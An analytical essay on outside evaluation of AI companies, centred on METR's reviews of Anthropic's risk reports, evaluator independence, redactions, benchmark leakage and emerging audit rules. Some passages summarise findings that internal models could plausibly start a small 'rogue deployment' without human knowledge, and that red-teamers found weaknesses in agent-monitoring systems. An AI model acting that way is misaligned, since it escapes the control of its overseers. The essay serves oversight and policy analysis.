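METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because, in months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field. The second reason is weaker than the first, since the public could not see how Anthropic's own researchers were using the model. Even so, METR could reach a firm view only because it had evidence that did not come from Anthropic.

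### Agreement based on the company's own report

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and described the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

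Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they thought it was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

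METR agreed with Anthropic because of the model's limited ability. For the next model, that reason matters more than the agreement itself, because it stops applying as models improve. The reviewers also worked from the same document, so their agreement adds little evidence that its facts are right.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

Anthropic gave METR far more access for the November review. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what they could use, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too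 sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Scores on one index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR did the analysis, but it used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and scores that Anthropic supplied. If a grader behind those scores had become more lenient over the same period, progress would have looked faster than it was. METR could look for such a problem, but readers can't. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

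Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. That is a serious reason not to publish the details, but a weaker one for keeping them from a second evaluator who would also be bound to secrecy.

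### Who decides what counts as dangerous

Much of METR's work starts from Anthropic's definitions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. That threshold comes from Anthropic's own safety policy, which the company can revise. Its August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous risk report. A revision can be an improvement, and METR had criticized the earlier focus on full automation, but Anthropic still decides when a model has reached the threshold.

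Within days of METR's review, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold. thezvi objected that nobody could say so with confidence after METR's estimate. Anthropic's conclusion and METR's estimate do not strictly conflict, because the estimate referred to a more advanced internal model. But however good METR's measurements were, it had no say in Anthropic's decision.

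Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to talk of auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies do not make standardized safety claims that an outsider could verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Unlike an accountant, who can check a company's books against accepted rules, an AI auditor has to work out many of the rules first, often with the company's help.

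METR has sometimes chosen which danger to test for. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' private reasoning. METR asked whether those models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It found that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down. METR chose the question, ran its own tests and did not need the companies' approval to publish the final report. Of METR's work in 2026, this report comes closest to being independent in organization, data and definition.

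### Pressures on the evaluator

METR itself acknowledged that even that arrangement had limits. A company could leave the project silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and withdrew. If, for example, three of ten companies got a bad result and two of those three left, the published results would show one bad result among eight companies, or 12.5%, when the true share was 30%.

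The companies could also remove private details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the details highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR explained that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and it stands by its conclusions. Each choice seems defensible, but all of them favor the companies.

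Gyges (2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*) argues that METR is not independent even as an organization. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

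The staffing objection may weaken, since METR announced funding commitments of about $71 million in August 2026. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access, but Mother Jones notes that such access remains at the company's discretion. A company that dislikes a finding could therefore decline the next review instead of suppressing the finding.

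These pressures affect some kinds of work less. In March, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents, and in October researchers from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses. When a researcher demonstrates a way around a monitor, the company can reproduce it, and the researcher's friendships don't affect whether it works. Social ties matter more when an evaluator finds nothing or has to judge whether a risk is "low".

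### Random tasks, leaks and new tasks

An outside evaluator with its own test still has to keep the developer from tailoring a model to that test. Truong and colleagues (2026) analyze testing as a game between a developer and an evaluator. In their account, choosing tasks at random aligns the two sides' incentives, leaked tasks weaken that alignment, and new tasks restore it.

An example with invented numbers shows why. An evaluator has a pool of 1,000 tasks that the current system fails, and will test the next version on 100 of them, drawn at random. The developer has 20 days. It can make one narrow repair a day, each fixing one task, or spend all 20 days on a general improvement that fixes 50 tasks across the pool. If the developer doesn't know which tasks will be drawn, the narrow repairs raise the expected score by 2 percentage points and the general improvement raises it by 5. The general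 improvement is then the better way both to raise the score and to improve the system.

If all 100 tasks leak, narrowly repairing 20 of them adds 20 points, while the general improvement still adds 5. Even a small leak can make narrow repairs the better choice. If four tasks leak, the developer can repair those and spend the other 16 days on tasks picked at random, for an expected gain of about 5.5 points. With a fresh draw from the pool, the general improvement is the better choice again.

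No method of drawing tasks, however, rewards the developer for fixing a kind of failure that the pool leaves out.

Leaked solutions affect METR's tests too. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, a collection that METR uses, have public solutions that are almost certainly in models' training data. METR's best-known benchmark, which estimates the length of tasks that models can complete, includes 97 HCAST tasks, but it is unclear how many of them are among the 64 with public solutions. Leaked solutions inflate scores, so they don't undermine METR's conclusion in May that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, but they would weaken a claim that models have become much more capable.

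METR also builds new tasks. In MirrorCode, a set it made with Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. METR (2026) reports that agents can complete some tasks in the set that would take a person weeks. Anyone can check the result by comparing what the new program does with what the original does. METR has also used eight open-ended challenges, from hacking its own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Those are harder to score against a reference.

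### When outsiders use models too

Outside evaluators are as short of labor as developers, and some also use models, as Epoch AI did to review FrontierMath. An outside evaluator that used Anthropic's tool Petri, with Petri's public scenarios and a Claude judge, would be independent as an organization but would depend on Anthropic for the scenarios and the grader.

METR's reviews give more detail about what companies withheld than about models' role in METR's own tests. The May review lists METR's sources in detail and refers readers to a separate paper for its measurement method, but it does not discuss whether models helped to build or grade the tests. METR, the UK AI Security Institute and other outside bodies could publish the same record of models' contributions that a developer should keep. Without such a record, readers can't tell whether two evaluators agree because they are right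 or because they used the same model.

### What insiders know

There is a good case for leaving much of the measurement to insiders, because they know how the company trained a model, which tests broke and what staff use it for. METR revised its understanding of what might slow AI progress at Anthropic several times as it received more detailed information, and it remained unsure of its final view. A reviewer who stopped after the first batch of documents would have reported something different.

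Anthropic also saw the acceleration earlier than METR did. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup, while Anthropic had estimated one of 1.5 times or more in a system card six weeks before. The company's own estimate was the more alarming one in this case, so outside evaluation did not correct complacency inside the company.

An outside organization does not necessarily build better tests. According to Anthropic, one outside partner built the evaluations involved in all four incidents in which misconfigured tests gave Claude models internet access. Using the same partner repeatedly spread the error across several evaluations.

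But insiders' knowledge did not help them see what was wrong with the staff survey. METR needed only the list of questions to notice that the lowest answer was "below 50%", and only a few messages to find the miscounted reply. Outsiders seem most useful when they can choose what to ask for and insiders have to produce it. Anthropic discovered the fourth of those incidents while collecting transcripts for METR.

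### The rules now taking shape

So far, companies have mostly set the terms of outside evaluation, and the US government has begun to add its own. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The agreement carries out voluntary commitments they signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. A company that picks its own auditor can also favor one that is easy to satisfy.

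Three proposals in Congress would go further, though none is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike METR, they would have a right of access that no company could withdraw. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and several generations of models could appear in that time.

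As reported, these measures cover who may inspect and what the government may stop, but they do not address tests that a model wrote or graded. An auditor could therefore comply by checking that a company had run a test correctly, even if the company's own model produced the test's items, grader and summary. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closer to addressing this because it requires independent sources of information in the design of tests for systemic risk.

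A short rule on model-written tests could require companies to tell the auditor which parts of each evaluation a model had written. It could also require the auditor to run some tests whose cases, grader and threshold all came from outside the company.
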